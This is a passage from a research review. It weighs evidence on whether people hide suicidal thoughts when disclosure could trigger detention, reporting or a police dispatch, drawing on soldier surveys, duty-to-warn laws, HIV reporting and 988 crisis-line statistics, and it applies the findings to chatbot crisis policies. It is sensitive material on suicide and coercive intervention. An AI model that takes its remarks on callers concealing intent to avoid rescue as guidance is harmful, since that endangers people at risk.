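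In 2008, Warner and colleagues (2011) invited 2,500 soldiers from a brigade about to leave Iraq to answer anonymously the same questions that appear on the compulsory post-deployment health form, and 1,712 agreed. According to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts on the anonymous survey and 1.2% on the official form. For depression or post-traumatic stress disorder the figures were 12.1% and 4.2%, and for worries about conflict at home 8.6% and 5.4%. The gap was proportionally larger for more serious problems.

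The anonymous group consisted of volunteers, and nobody could match their forms to the official ones, so some of the gap may come from who chose to take part. The discomfort soldiers reported also doesn't account for the whole gap. About 20% of those who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder said they were uncomfortable answering the official form honestly, yet that form picked up only about a third as many cases as the anonymous one. Either more soldiers held back than admitted it, or something besides fear contributed to the gap.

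Many soldiers believed that a positive answer would delay their return home, though a former Army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that this was never official policy. They also worried about their careers and about what superiors and comrades would think. The soldiers were disclosing to their employer, which few civilians do, so the military results probably overstate how much most people would hold back from a doctor.

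### A random test of promises

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) came closest to randomly assigning the consequences of disclosure. In this trial, 562 students at three Californian high schools each listened to one of three recordings of a visit to the doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised it with exceptions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor.

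Among students who heard a promise of confidentiality, whether complete or conditional, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drug use or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The promises had a larger effect on whether students would return, with 67% willing to do so after a promise and 53% without one. The exceptions in the conditional promise mattered here, as 62% would return after hearing it, compared with 72% after the complete promise.

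A doctor cannot honestly promise complete secrecy, because a patient in immediate danger is one of the usual exceptions. Hearing the exceptions, rather than a promise of complete secrecy, put about one student in ten off returning. Of the students who heard the exceptions, 62% were willing to return, compared with 53% of those whose doctor said nothing about confidentiality, though a gap of that size between groups of fewer than 200 could be chance. Ford and colleagues called for research into wording that explains the limits without driving adolescents away.

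The trial measured what students thought they would do with an imaginary doctor, and it did not ask about suicide separately. A teenager may be willing to discuss contraception with a doctor who promises confidentiality but still hide a wish to die, since suicide is the topic most likely to fall under the exceptions to that promise. The effect on actual disclosure of suicidal thoughts could be larger than 7.5 percentage points, because more is at stake, or smaller, because people in a crisis may not believe the promise.

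### Typing to software

In the app studies, participants reported suicidal thoughts to a phone and then denied them to an interviewer. This seems to support the view, often held by people who study chatbots, that it is easier to confide in software than in a person, but the phone asked about the present moment and the interviewer about the past week or two. In the one comparison in which Shin and colleagues kept the period and wording the same, adolescents disclosed no more in an on-screen survey than to an interviewer. Of the 73 adolescents, 65 gave the same answer to both, five reported suicidal thoughts only to the interviewer, and three only in the survey. They did both in a single call with research staff, so they knew that a person would see what they typed.

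*Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of studies that use apps to ask people about suicidal thoughts, includes one study in which 69% of participants reported notably more suicidal thinking through the app than on a conventional questionnaire. Neither method used an interviewer, so the difference cannot be due to a human listener.

People are sometimes more open with those who have more power over them. In *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, Hom and colleagues surveyed undergraduates, who reported being most accurate about their suicidal thoughts with mental health professionals, even though professionals are better placed than a friend or parent to start a hospital admission. The students said that wanting emotional support and wanting to be understood made it easier to be honest.

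Disclosing suicidal thoughts in the app used by Shin and colleagues could also have consequences much like those with some chatbots now. The research team checked the answers every day. If an adolescent reported imminent intent or trouble staying safe, a psychologist contacted them, and told a parent if the risk did not subside. The 48 adolescents still reported suicidal thoughts an average of 14 times each. The possibility of an alert did not stop disclosure altogether, though the study cannot show what the adolescents left out.

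These adolescents were an unusually willing group. They needed a parent's consent to join, which would have deterred many who were afraid of a parent finding out, and they could earn up to $100. Most of their entries were also far below the level that would trigger a call. Their behaviour suggests that teenagers will put up with an alert system if they have agreed to it and it acts only on serious danger, but it does not show how they would react if a company added one to a chatbot they were already using.

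Unlike a questionnaire, a chatbot also replies. It may comfort the person, press for details or stop the conversation, any of which can change what the person types next. The app studies are therefore informative about a person's first disclosure to a machine, but much less so about later messages in a conversation.

### How much of the gap is fear

The table puts the main comparisons on one scale. The shortfall is the proportion by which disclosure falls when it could have greater consequences or, in Ford's trial, when the doctor does not promise confidentiality.

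| Study | Fewer consequences | More consequences | Shortfall | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anestis and Green, same soldiers | 9.4% | 6.0% | 36% | Order of the two measures |
| Vannoy and colleagues, two written forms | 5.1% | 3.0% | 41% | Timing and wording |
| Vannoy and colleagues, anonymous form and interview | 5.1% | 0.9% | 82% | Timing, wording, speaking to a clinician |
| Warner and colleagues, anonymous and official forms | 4.7% | 1.2% | 74% | Who took part |
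| Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues, assistant and clinician | 12.5% | 7.7% | 38% | Listener, question, up to two weeks' delay |
| Ford and colleagues, promise and no promise | 46.5% | 39% | 16% | Nothing, but the visit was imaginary |

The shortfalls in disclosure are smaller in studies where the conditions compared have fewer other differences. The 82% and 74% figures are too high to attribute to fear alone, since speaking face to face or a different mix of participants could account for much of them. The National Guard's 36% is the best estimate, because the same people answered twice and the mismatches in the unexpected direction allow a rough correction for chance. The similar figures from Vannoy's written forms and the New York outpatients add little support, because each has flaws that could have raised or lowered it.

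Among people who would report suicidal thoughts in private, probably between a sixth and two-fifths stay silent when a report could lead a professional to intervene. At least some concealment is therefore a response to the consequences, though most people who would disclose in private still do so. The studies don't measure how close each person is to an attempt. If those who stay silent resemble the more depressed patients who told only the research assistant, their share of the danger is larger than their share of the group.

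All these figures compare what people disclose when somebody may act on it with what they disclose when nobody will, or when only a less powerful person will. Soldiers faced a referral that would go on record, and outpatients faced a clinician who could send them to hospital. The chatbot responses most like these are human review and alerts to parents or emergency services, so the shortfalls in disclosure cannot be applied to chatbots that only give a helpline number.

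## Fear of coercion, avoidance of care and changes in reporting law

The soldiers, outpatients and students in these comparisons had all turned up and answered questions. Studies like these miss people who avoid care altogether because they fear losing control over what happens next. Researchers have tried to study this group by interviewing people about past treatment, following patients after a forced hospital stay, and examining what happened across whole states when a law changed what professionals had to report.

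### Distrust after bad experiences of care

In *Supporting mental health conversations among youth with neurodevelopmental disorders through digital storytelling*, some young people had stopped seeking help from services after bad encounters with staff, who they said took too little time, showed little interest or played down their distress. One had voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward as a danger to themselves and stayed seven weeks, but thought outpatient care could have been enough. Inadequate care, as well as excessive intervention, can apparently drive people away.

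Distrust can persist even when patients control their own admission. *The Idea of Not Having to Prove Anything* is about a scheme that lets adolescents admit themselves to hospital for a short stay. One adolescent would not have wanted to sign up because she did not trust the service enough. But forced treatment does not leave everyone distrustful. In *Backed into a Corner*, a study of involuntary treatment in British Columbia, one person doubted they would have survived without outside intervention, while others felt staff had treated them like criminals.

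People can also fear detention without having experienced it. *Barriers and Enablers to Shared Decision Making in Psychiatric Medication Management* found that the fear often came from a general awareness of the law. One man decided not to tell a psychiatrist what was going on in his mind because he did not want to end up in hospital. *The role of fear in mental health service users' experiences* argues that avoiding services can be a rational response to such fears.

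Fear of coercion can also push people into care, so a patient's attendance is a poor measure of trust. Some patients accept "voluntary" treatment because they expect staff to force them if they refuse, according to *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*. In studies cited in *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, 22–25% of voluntary patients felt coerced, compared with 74–80% of involuntary ones.

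Studies disagree about whether coercion keeps people away from care afterwards. *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* summarises one in which patients who had ever been hospitalised involuntarily were more likely to be reluctant to seek outpatient treatment for fear of coercion. It also cites several that found no link between coercion during a hospital stay and patients' later behaviour. In one, by Rain and colleagues, patients who felt coerced were no less likely than others to take their medication or use services after discharge. Both results can be true, since someone may dread going back but still go because they need a prescription. But the Rain study followed people who had already been inpatients, so it could not count those who had avoided care from the start out of fear.

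### Suicide after a forced hospital stay

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) reports that Jordan and McNiel (2020) found that patients who perceived their hospital stay as coercive were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards. Coercion might raise the risk by damaging trust, but patients who arrive determined to die may both resent admission more and be more likely to attempt suicide whatever the hospital does.

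The same problem affects most research on suicide after hospital care. A meta-analysis cited in *Beyond risk* put the suicide rate in the first three months after discharge at about 100 times the global average. Hospitals admit people because they are in crisis, so a high rate would be expected even if admission helped. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* reports that most studies find a higher risk after involuntary care, while a few find a lower risk or no difference. The result can depend on which patients researchers compare. *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure* describes two studies of suicides in hospital. One matched patients by diagnosis and linked compulsory admission to more suicides, and the other did not match them and found fewer.

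Emanuel and colleagues got around this by using the element of chance in which doctor a patient sees. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, relatives, doctors or police officers can report someone as a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness. Police take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to hold them for up to five days. Each doctor takes the next most urgent case on the list, so chance largely determines whether a patient sees a doctor who is more or less inclined to hold people.

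The researchers compared patients who could have met the same set of doctors, at the same hospital and on similar shifts. Doctors near the lenient end of the range detained 64% of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end detained 93%. So of every 100 patients, a strict doctor would detain about 29 whom a lenient one would release. Because the two doctors' patients should otherwise be alike, any later difference in outcomes should come from detaining those 29. If detention raised each of those 29 patients' risk of death by one percentage point, the strict doctor would have about 0.3 more deaths per 100 patients. The researchers estimated the effect of detention by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in detention rates.

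They applied this to 16,630 first-time evaluations of working-age adults between 2014 and 2023. About 43% were borderline cases, whom some doctors would detain and others would not. Without detention, 1.1% of these patients would have died by suicide or overdose within three months, and detention added 1.0 percentage point. It also raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. The researchers found signs that detention disrupted people's lives. Earnings fell by about 19% in the following quarter, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter went to one.

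These figures don't apply to people so clearly in danger that every doctor would detain them. Allegheny County also detains 78% of those it evaluates, so its borderline patients may be less ill than those in a county that detains a smaller share. The death figures combine suicides with overdoses, many of which may have been accidents. The method is also valid only if the evaluating doctor affects a patient's later life solely through the decision to detain. Nobody can test that directly, but it is plausible because other doctors treat the patients on the ward.

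The study measures the effects of detention on people who have already been reported, not concealment, and Emanuel and colleagues leave open how stricter detention would affect trust among people who might be detained in future. The results do suggest that a borderline patient who hides suicidal thoughts from a doctor may avoid a harmful hospital stay, while someone in obvious danger may miss one that would have saved their life.

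Detention did not appear to make patients in borderline cases avoid care, and if anything their use of outpatient care rose slightly. But the researchers had data on outpatient care only for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and patients who keep appointments may still say less at them. A separate test used differences in how often officials decided that a report justified an evaluation, with some approving 73% of reports and others 95%. It found no significant effect of being evaluated on deaths or violent crime, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out harm.

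### Laws that make therapists report threats

A change in the law can affect people who never see a therapist, and state death records include those people. The best-known change followed a killing near the University of California, Berkeley. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him briefly detained, but a superior had him released, and nobody warned Tarasoff before Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

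Most states then adopted some version of this duty to warn. Many require therapists to act, others only allow them to break confidentiality, and a few have no such law. In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), the economist Griffin Edwards used these differences as a natural experiment, comparing each state's homicide rate before and after its law with the rates in other states from 1981 to 2003. Where the law required therapists to act, homicides rose by about 5%. The published article, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), reports an increase of 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people.

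Edwards suggests several ways a law meant to prevent killings could cause them. Therapists explain the duty to new patients, who may then hide violent thoughts or stay away from therapy. Therapists may also turn away dangerous patients to avoid being sued. In each case the violent thoughts go untreated. Edwards acknowledges that the data cannot show whether patients hid their thoughts or therapists avoided the patients. In earlier surveys, 25% of therapists in 1978 and 60% in 1993 reported that patients had become more reluctant to talk, but therapists had reason to exaggerate the harm done by a law that exposed them to lawsuits.

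Several checks support the estimate. The increase was about 7 percentage points larger for killings by someone the victim knew, which makes sense because the duty usually applies only when the therapist can identify the intended victim. Laws that allowed but did not require therapists to break confidentiality had no clear effect. Laws made by judges in civil cases, who are less likely than legislators to be responding to rising crime, had much the same effect as laws passed by legislatures. The laws did not predict car theft, larceny or robbery more often than chance would.

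The main reason for doubt is the size of the effect. Edwards cites an estimate that people who had recently used mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in Britain. If the American share was similar and all the extra killings came from this group, the laws would have had to increase its killings by half. Including people whom the laws had kept out of therapy would make the group larger, but the required effect would still be very large. Clinicians also rarely carried out the duty as the law specified, according to *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998). Such a law could still frighten patients, but only if they had heard of it.

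Another weakness is that many states passed their laws in the late 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in American cities. Edwards had no consistent measure of crack use and relied on drug deaths for the earlier years and cocaine arrests for the later ones. If a state adopted its law just as crack arrived, the law would appear to have caused the killings. Econometricians have since shown that this method can also mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows over time, because early adopters then serve as a comparison for later ones. The estimate also depended on how Edwards set up the analysis. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010) reproduced the summary of an early draft with an estimate nearly twice as large.

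Duty-to-warn laws concern threats to other people, so any effect on suicide would come indirectly, through weaker confidentiality. *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws, but no increase among adults. Teenagers may fear a breach of confidentiality more, since it could reach their parents. But adults in therapy have the same reason to fear being reported, so the lack of an increase among them counts against the idea that these laws make patients in general less honest or less willing to seek care.

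Liability for suicide itself is closer to a chatbot company's situation. *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) compared states by whether families could sue a doctor for malpractice that led to a suicide. Suicides were 12.8% higher in states that held psychiatrists liable but not other doctors. Psychiatrists at risk of being sued may take on fewer suicidal patients, which could explain the difference even if patients hid nothing. Edwards worked on all three studies and used similar methods, so an error in the method could affect them all.

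### Did people avoid HIV tests when states began recording names?

Named HIV reporting is a useful counterexample because critics predicted that it would drive people away from testing, and researchers could then count how many came. From the 1980s, American states began to require doctors and laboratories to give the health department the names of people who tested positive. Several early surveys of people at risk suggested that they would avoid testing as a result.

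Researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, examined HIV testing at publicly funded sites in six states before and after named reporting began. In the year after the change, the number of tests rose in four states and fell in Louisiana and Michigan, California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS* reported in 1998. The totals did not show declines in some of the groups at highest risk. Testing fell among gay men in Louisiana and Tennessee, and among people who injected drugs in Louisiana, Michigan and New Jersey. In Michigan, testing among people who injected drugs fell by about a third, although total testing barely changed.

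New York began named HIV reporting in June 2000. Tesoriero, Battles and colleagues (2008) found in *The effect of name-based reporting and partner notification on HIV testing* that testing did not fall in public programmes or among Medicaid patients, and that testing in pregnancy kept rising. They also interviewed 761 people at high risk of HIV in four cities. Rauscher (2008) reports in *Name-based HIV reporting doesn't deter testing* that only 26.4% knew that the state recorded names. Fear of being named to the government was a reason for avoiding or delaying a test for 5.1%, and only one person called it the most important reason.

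Some evidence suggests that named reporting did deter people from testing. In the New York interviews, people who had never had a test were more likely than others to cite the fear of being named, even though only 12.3% of them knew about the rule. The testing counts covered roughly a fifth of tests in the state and left out private doctors. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argued that the six-state study did not justify named reporting. It cited figures showing that people in states without named reporting had an average of 304 CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, when they tested positive, compared with 225 in states with it. People in states with named reporting may have put off testing until they were sicker, which a count of tests might not show, but the states may also have differed in other ways.

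Anonymous testing probably softened the effect. New York kept it, and the CDC advised states to offer it because its absence might deter some people at high risk, according to *CDC recommends all states make anonymous HIV testing available*. Even so, in New Jersey between 1995 and 1998, 229,913 people took a test under their own name and only 31,644 took an anonymous one, according to Relias Media's *Names reporting fallout continues in states' battles*. The share testing positive was higher among those who gave their names (3.26% against 2.21%), so among those tested, people with HIV were not more likely than others to choose the anonymous test.

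Named reporting may also have brought less benefit than its supporters expected. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 1999) described a study of nearly 2,000 people in which those who tested anonymously told an average of four partners about their infection. For people tested by name in states with named reporting, the average number of partners told was also four, even counting those the health department contacted.

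### Stated fears and actual behaviour

The gap between what people said and what they did was especially clear in Ottawa, where the media reported on the prosecution of a man for not disclosing his HIV status. *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* combines interviews with 27 local men who had sex with men and counts of HIV tests from 2008 to 2011. Interviewees believed that the health department openly shared patients' information with the police, yet the number of tests did not change significantly after the publicity. Men who distrusted the department may have been tested anyway to learn the result, or a few may have stayed away while other men came in for tests.

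Named reporting may also have had little effect because few people knew about it. Most people in a CDC survey did not know their state's policy, so the New York result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a rule that everyone knew about. The CDC still thought that reporting rules might deter or delay some people, particularly gay men.

The consequences differed too. Being named on a confidential health register is much less serious than being held on a locked ward, and a positive HIV test can lead to treatment. The HIV studies are therefore good evidence that people overstate how much a mild reporting rule will deter them, but weak evidence about how they would respond to the threat of detention.

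### What carries over to chatbots

People who fear the consequences of an HIV test can avoid it, but they cannot take it and choose the result. A chatbot user, however, can keep talking every day while denying suicidal thoughts. Steady testing numbers in New York show that people did not withdraw from testing, but not whether they would have concealed something if they could. Similarly, steady user numbers after a chatbot company introduces alerts would not show whether users had started hiding suicidal thoughts.

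Studying changes in the law can show that professionals may be the ones who withdraw, which surveys of patients tend to miss. A therapist who fears a lawsuit can decline a risky patient, and a company that fears one can introduce hard stops that end conversations about suicide. In both cases, fewer people talk about suicide even though they are no less willing to. A company may therefore record fewer disclosures partly because its chatbot cuts people off.

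American states changed their reporting laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without a rule. A chatbot company can change its policy for all users overnight, often together with a new model, which leaves no comparison group. It could create one by introducing an alert in some regions several months before others, while keeping the model and the detector the same everywhere. It would still have to survey users in both groups about whether they had heard of the alert, because it might otherwise mistake ignorance of the policy for acceptance.

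## Crisis lines, referrals and emergency help sent without consent

Crisis lines come close to offering the comparison that chatbot companies lack, because their policies differ. Some send police or an ambulance to callers who have not agreed to it, a practice called rescue without consent. Others refuse to do so and tell callers so in advance.

### When a line acts against the caller's wishes

America's 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 local centres that answer calls, texts and chats to a single national number. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation and to assess the safety of anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days. The strictest rules apply to people who are attempting suicide or at imminent risk. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide*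 (2024) describes imminent risk as a stated desire and intent to die, together with the capability to carry it out.

The counsellor must first try the least invasive option, such as agreeing on a safety plan. The policy calls sending emergency services a last resort, but requires it, with or without consent, if the person will not or cannot take steps to stay safe. A supervisor later reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. An earlier version of the policy, released in December 2022, dropped the term "active rescue". Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, an outlet critical of psychiatry, that the 2022 version was not very different in practice from the one it replaced.

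Samaritans, which covers the UK and Ireland, bases its approach on callers' right to make their own decisions, which it promises to support. Its volunteers cannot see callers' numbers. Samaritans' *Contact a Samaritan* lists eight exceptions to confidentiality. One lets volunteers call an ambulance for a caller who seems incapable of making rational decisions, and another covers identifiable children and vulnerable adults at risk of harm. The rule at 988, the American line, depends mainly on how much danger the caller is in, while Samaritans' ambulance exception depends on whether the caller can still think clearly. An adult who calmly describes a plan to die could therefore be sent emergency help by 988 but not by Samaritans.

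Two American services go further. Samaritans NYC, a hotline, does not use caller ID or trace calls, and promises not to send police or an ambulance without consent. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line staffed by trans people, calls the authorities only if the caller asks, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child abuse laws require it. According to Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, one of the most common questions from callers is "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?" This suggests that at least some people ask about the consequences before deciding what to say.

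### How often 988 sends police or an ambulance

According to 988 Lifeline's public page *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, less than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and over half of these dispatches have the caller's consent. Vibrant Emotional Health is the non-profit that runs the network. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, by its research director, Drapeau (2024), gives the counts that centres reported between 2019 and 2023.

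| Result | Local centres that reported | National back-up centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Help sent with consent | 16,779 (0.85%) | 10,125 (0.88%) |
| Help sent without consent | 16,402 (0.83%) | 7,281 (0.63%) |
| Help sent, person not found | 5,578 (0.28%) | 2,051 (0.18%) |
| All dispatches | 38,759 (2.0%) | 19,457 (1.7%) |

Of all the dispatches in the table, 46% had the caller's consent, 41% did not, and in 13% the emergency services could not find the person. "Over half" is true only if one leaves out that last group.

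Crisis centres sent emergency services without the caller's consent on about one call in 130. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* reports 6.5 million contacts in 2024, and about two-thirds of all contacts since 988 launched have been calls. If the rate has held, 988 centres now send emergency services to more than 30,000 callers a year without their consent.

The average understates the chance of a rescue without consent for callers who have the most to disclose. Such rescues equalled 25% of the calls that local centres classed as imminent risk, and 19% of those at the back-up centres. Drapeau warns that centres reported rescues and imminent risk separately, so some rescues may belong to other calls. But Gould and colleagues (2016), whose study he summarises, found nearly the same share, 24.6%, using forms that counsellors at eight centres filled in for each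 of 491 imminent-risk calls in 2012. The chance of a police visit is almost zero for a caller who says only that life feels pointless, but substantial for one who admits an intention to die and will not agree to a plan. Callers who know this have a reason not to admit that intention.

Callers also can't easily predict how a centre will respond. In a 2007 sample of 42,242 calls, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some of the gap may come from differences between callers, but the network concluded that centres differed substantially in how they defined or helped people at imminent risk. Drapeau wants a sharper definition of imminent risk, partly to make calling more predictable. He also cites Simon's objection that any prediction of imminent suicide is illusory because suicide risk can change from minute to minute.

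### Callers after a rescue, and people who never call

Researchers know much less about what happens to callers afterwards. The 988 policy requires centres to confirm that emergency services reached the person, but it does not require anyone to ask that person later whether the visit helped or whether they would call again. The study of forced evaluations around Pittsburgh is the nearest thing to outcome data. It found that detention raised deaths among patients whose cases were borderline, but relatives, doctors and police had reported those patients, and helpline callers may differ from them. 988 Lifeline's (2024) own statement on police involvement refers to the "questionable efficacy" of a law enforcement response for suicide prevention.

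Most accounts of what a rescue is like come from organisations that want to end the practice. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on help-seekers' experiences and argues that 988 has made interventions without consent systematic. Trans Lifeline also reports on its website that young callers often describe a rescue set off by another line. Some of these rescues revealed to families that the caller was trans, which in some cases led to abuse or homelessness. An ambulance bill can also cause a poor caller to lose their home. These accounts explain how a rescue might leave somebody worse off and less willing to call again. They cannot show how often this happens, because a line known for refusing rescues will hear disproportionately from people harmed by them.

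Trans Lifeline also surveyed about 800 trans Americans in 2015. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. About a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call, and one in five had been on an involuntary psychiatric hold. The figure for police or emergency contact is not a rate per hotline call. Only about 30% had ever called a hotline, so if all the contact came from their own calls, most callers would have had it. The answers therefore probably include emergency calls that someone else made. The finding about feeling unsafe is more informative because it comes from people who had never called a hotline. But it does not show that police were the reason, or whether these people would have called a line that promised not to send help without consent.

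In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults by the Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they might be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Most respondents were presumably not suicidal, and people with these concerns might still call. In an earlier study by Gould and colleagues (2012), 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalization as a barrier to help.

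Young adults in discussion groups run by Ghosh and colleagues also feared that a professional would report them, and they wanted to stay anonymous. All three kinds of evidence suggest that the fear of being reported is common. The number of calls it prevents is still unknown, because a survey would have to find people who considered calling in a crisis and decided against it.

Contacts with 988 grew from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, under a policy that requires sending emergency help without consent in some cases. So the policy deters too few people to cancel the effect of a shorter number and more publicity. It could still deter the minority at highest risk without much change in the total.

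### The case for sending help

The network wrote its rules on imminent risk after researchers found that counsellors were doing too little. Mishara and colleagues (2007) listened in on calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of them. In eight cases the caller had a change of mind, and in ten the counsellor took no rescue action. In data that Gould and colleagues collected in 2012, emergency services went to 77% of attempts in progress, and nearly half of all callers who were attempting suicide were sent them without their consent. Although these figures don't measure how many lives were saved, an ambulance is plainly more use than a respectful conversation to somebody who has already taken an overdose.

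There is also a moral argument for rescue. 988 Lifeline cites research that people are typically ambivalent about dying until the suicide is averted or complete, and infers that someone who contacts a suicide prevention service is probably ambivalent too. On this view, rescuing a caller supports the part of them that wanted to live. The argument is persuasive when an attempt is under way, but weaker when a caller has only described an intention, because a counsellor works with that same ambivalence in conversation, and sending police may end the conversation.

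Talking to a counsellor often seems to make a rescue unnecessary. In the 2012 data, counsellors judged that the risk had fallen enough that no rescue was needed in 192 of the 491 imminent-risk calls (39%). According to the US government agency that funds 988, most people feel less depressed and less suicidal after speaking to a counsellor (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*). Ajmani and colleagues also cite evidence that helplines reduce callers' immediate risk.

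A caller who realises that police may be on the way can claim to feel better and promise to see a friend. The counsellor would then record a reduced risk, and a concealed emergency would be counted as a success. Some of the 192 callers may have done this. An independent follow-up interview would be better evidence than the counsellor's own form.

### Suicide rates since 988 began

Two recent studies differ on whether 988 has reduced suicides. Patel, Liu and Jena published the more encouraging one in JAMA in April 2026. They used deaths from 1999 to mid-2022 to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without 988, then compared the projection with actual deaths through December 2024. They projected 39,901 deaths and counted 35,529, or 11% fewer, according to *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

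A projection cannot separate the effect of 988 from anything else that changed after July 2022, so Patel's team added comparisons. Suicides were 18% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most, compared with about 11% in the ten where calls rose least. The fall was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and there was no similar change in England. England had the Samaritans helpline throughout, so it is a comparison for the launch of a new line rather than for having a helpline at all. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University, who was not involved in the study, cautions that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally.

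The other study, *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* by Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, compared states by how many calls their own centres had failed to answer before 988. The new federal money should have helped most in the states with the most unanswered calls, and it did help those states answer more of their own calls. But the researchers could not detect a corresponding fall in suicides.

The two results may both be right. If 988 saves lives mainly because more people have heard of it, every state would gain at once, and a comparison of states by call-answering gaps would miss most of the benefit. Youth suicides may also have been falling for other reasons, and the states with the most calls may already have been doing more to prevent them. The gap between 18% and 11% is the most informative number in the JAMA study, since the same national trends affected both groups of states. It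 suggests that the line contributed something, but much less than the full 11%, because even the states with little growth in calls saw a fall of that size.

Neither study isolates the effect of rescue without consent. Every 988 centre follows the same policy, so any benefit could come from the conversations, the rescues or both, and the rescues could even be reducing it. Comparing centres that send police on few calls with centres that send them on many would address the question better.

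### How many people use the number they are shown

Most chatbot crisis policies only give the user a number, which helps only if people use it. Nepal and colleagues cite research that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line. On the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test of suicidal thoughts. About 70% score above the threshold for severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline (Van der Burgt, 2024, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*). These people had gone to a helpline's own website, so a chatbot user who mentions suicide in passing may be even less likely to call. Some people may not think of a helpline at all. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of Americans under 50, far more people said they might look to generative AI for mental health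 support than to 988.

Some of the refusal, known as help negation, comes from suicidal distress itself. Researchers suggest that suicidal thoughts distort reasoning and reinforce a habit of avoidance, so that staying away from help looks like the best solution. If this is right, many of the people most in need would decline a referral under any policy, even one with no chance of a police visit, and repeating the referral would not help much.

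Help negation has less support in studies of online referrals than one might expect. In the Koko trial, described below, neither suicidal thoughts nor overall risk level was related to how likely users said they were to use crisis services. In the Dutch trial, the severity of suicidal thoughts did not predict who clicked through to the helpline. But both trials selected people already in serious distress, and help negation may show up only when researchers compare them with people who are less ill.

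### A trial of answering objections first

If people decline a referral because they misunderstand what will follow, a service could ask what is holding them back and correct the misunderstanding. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019) on Koko, an anonymous peer support service that ran on messaging apps. In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service. Software, with three trained moderators judging the uncertain cases, identified 1,580 users whose posts showed signs of imminent danger from suicide, self-harm or abuse.

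All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 in the comparison group then continued using Koko as normal. Koko asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services. Those who answered "very likely" also continued as normal, and the rest saw a menu of five common worries. A user who tapped on a worry got a short, sympathetic reply. The reply about police visits explained that they are extremely rare and happen in less than one percent of cases.

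Five hours later Koko sent everyone a message asking whether they had tried any of the services, and 652 people (41%) answered. Of these, 48.9% of the group with the extra step said yes, compared with 39.8% of the comparison group. If everyone who did not answer is counted as not having used a service, the figures are 20.5% (159 of 775) and 16.1% (130 of 805). On that count, Koko would have to show the extra step to about 23 people for one more to report using a service.

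The extra step probably worked by getting reluctant users to try the services. About a fifth of the users who got the step and answered the follow-up had said they were very likely to use the services, and 69% of them reported doing so, compared with 43% of the reluctant majority. If the comparison group had the same mix, and its willing users also reached 69%, then only about 32% of its reluctant users tried a service. The effect on reluctant users would then be roughly 11 percentage points. This is an estimate, because nobody asked the comparison group how likely they were to use the services.

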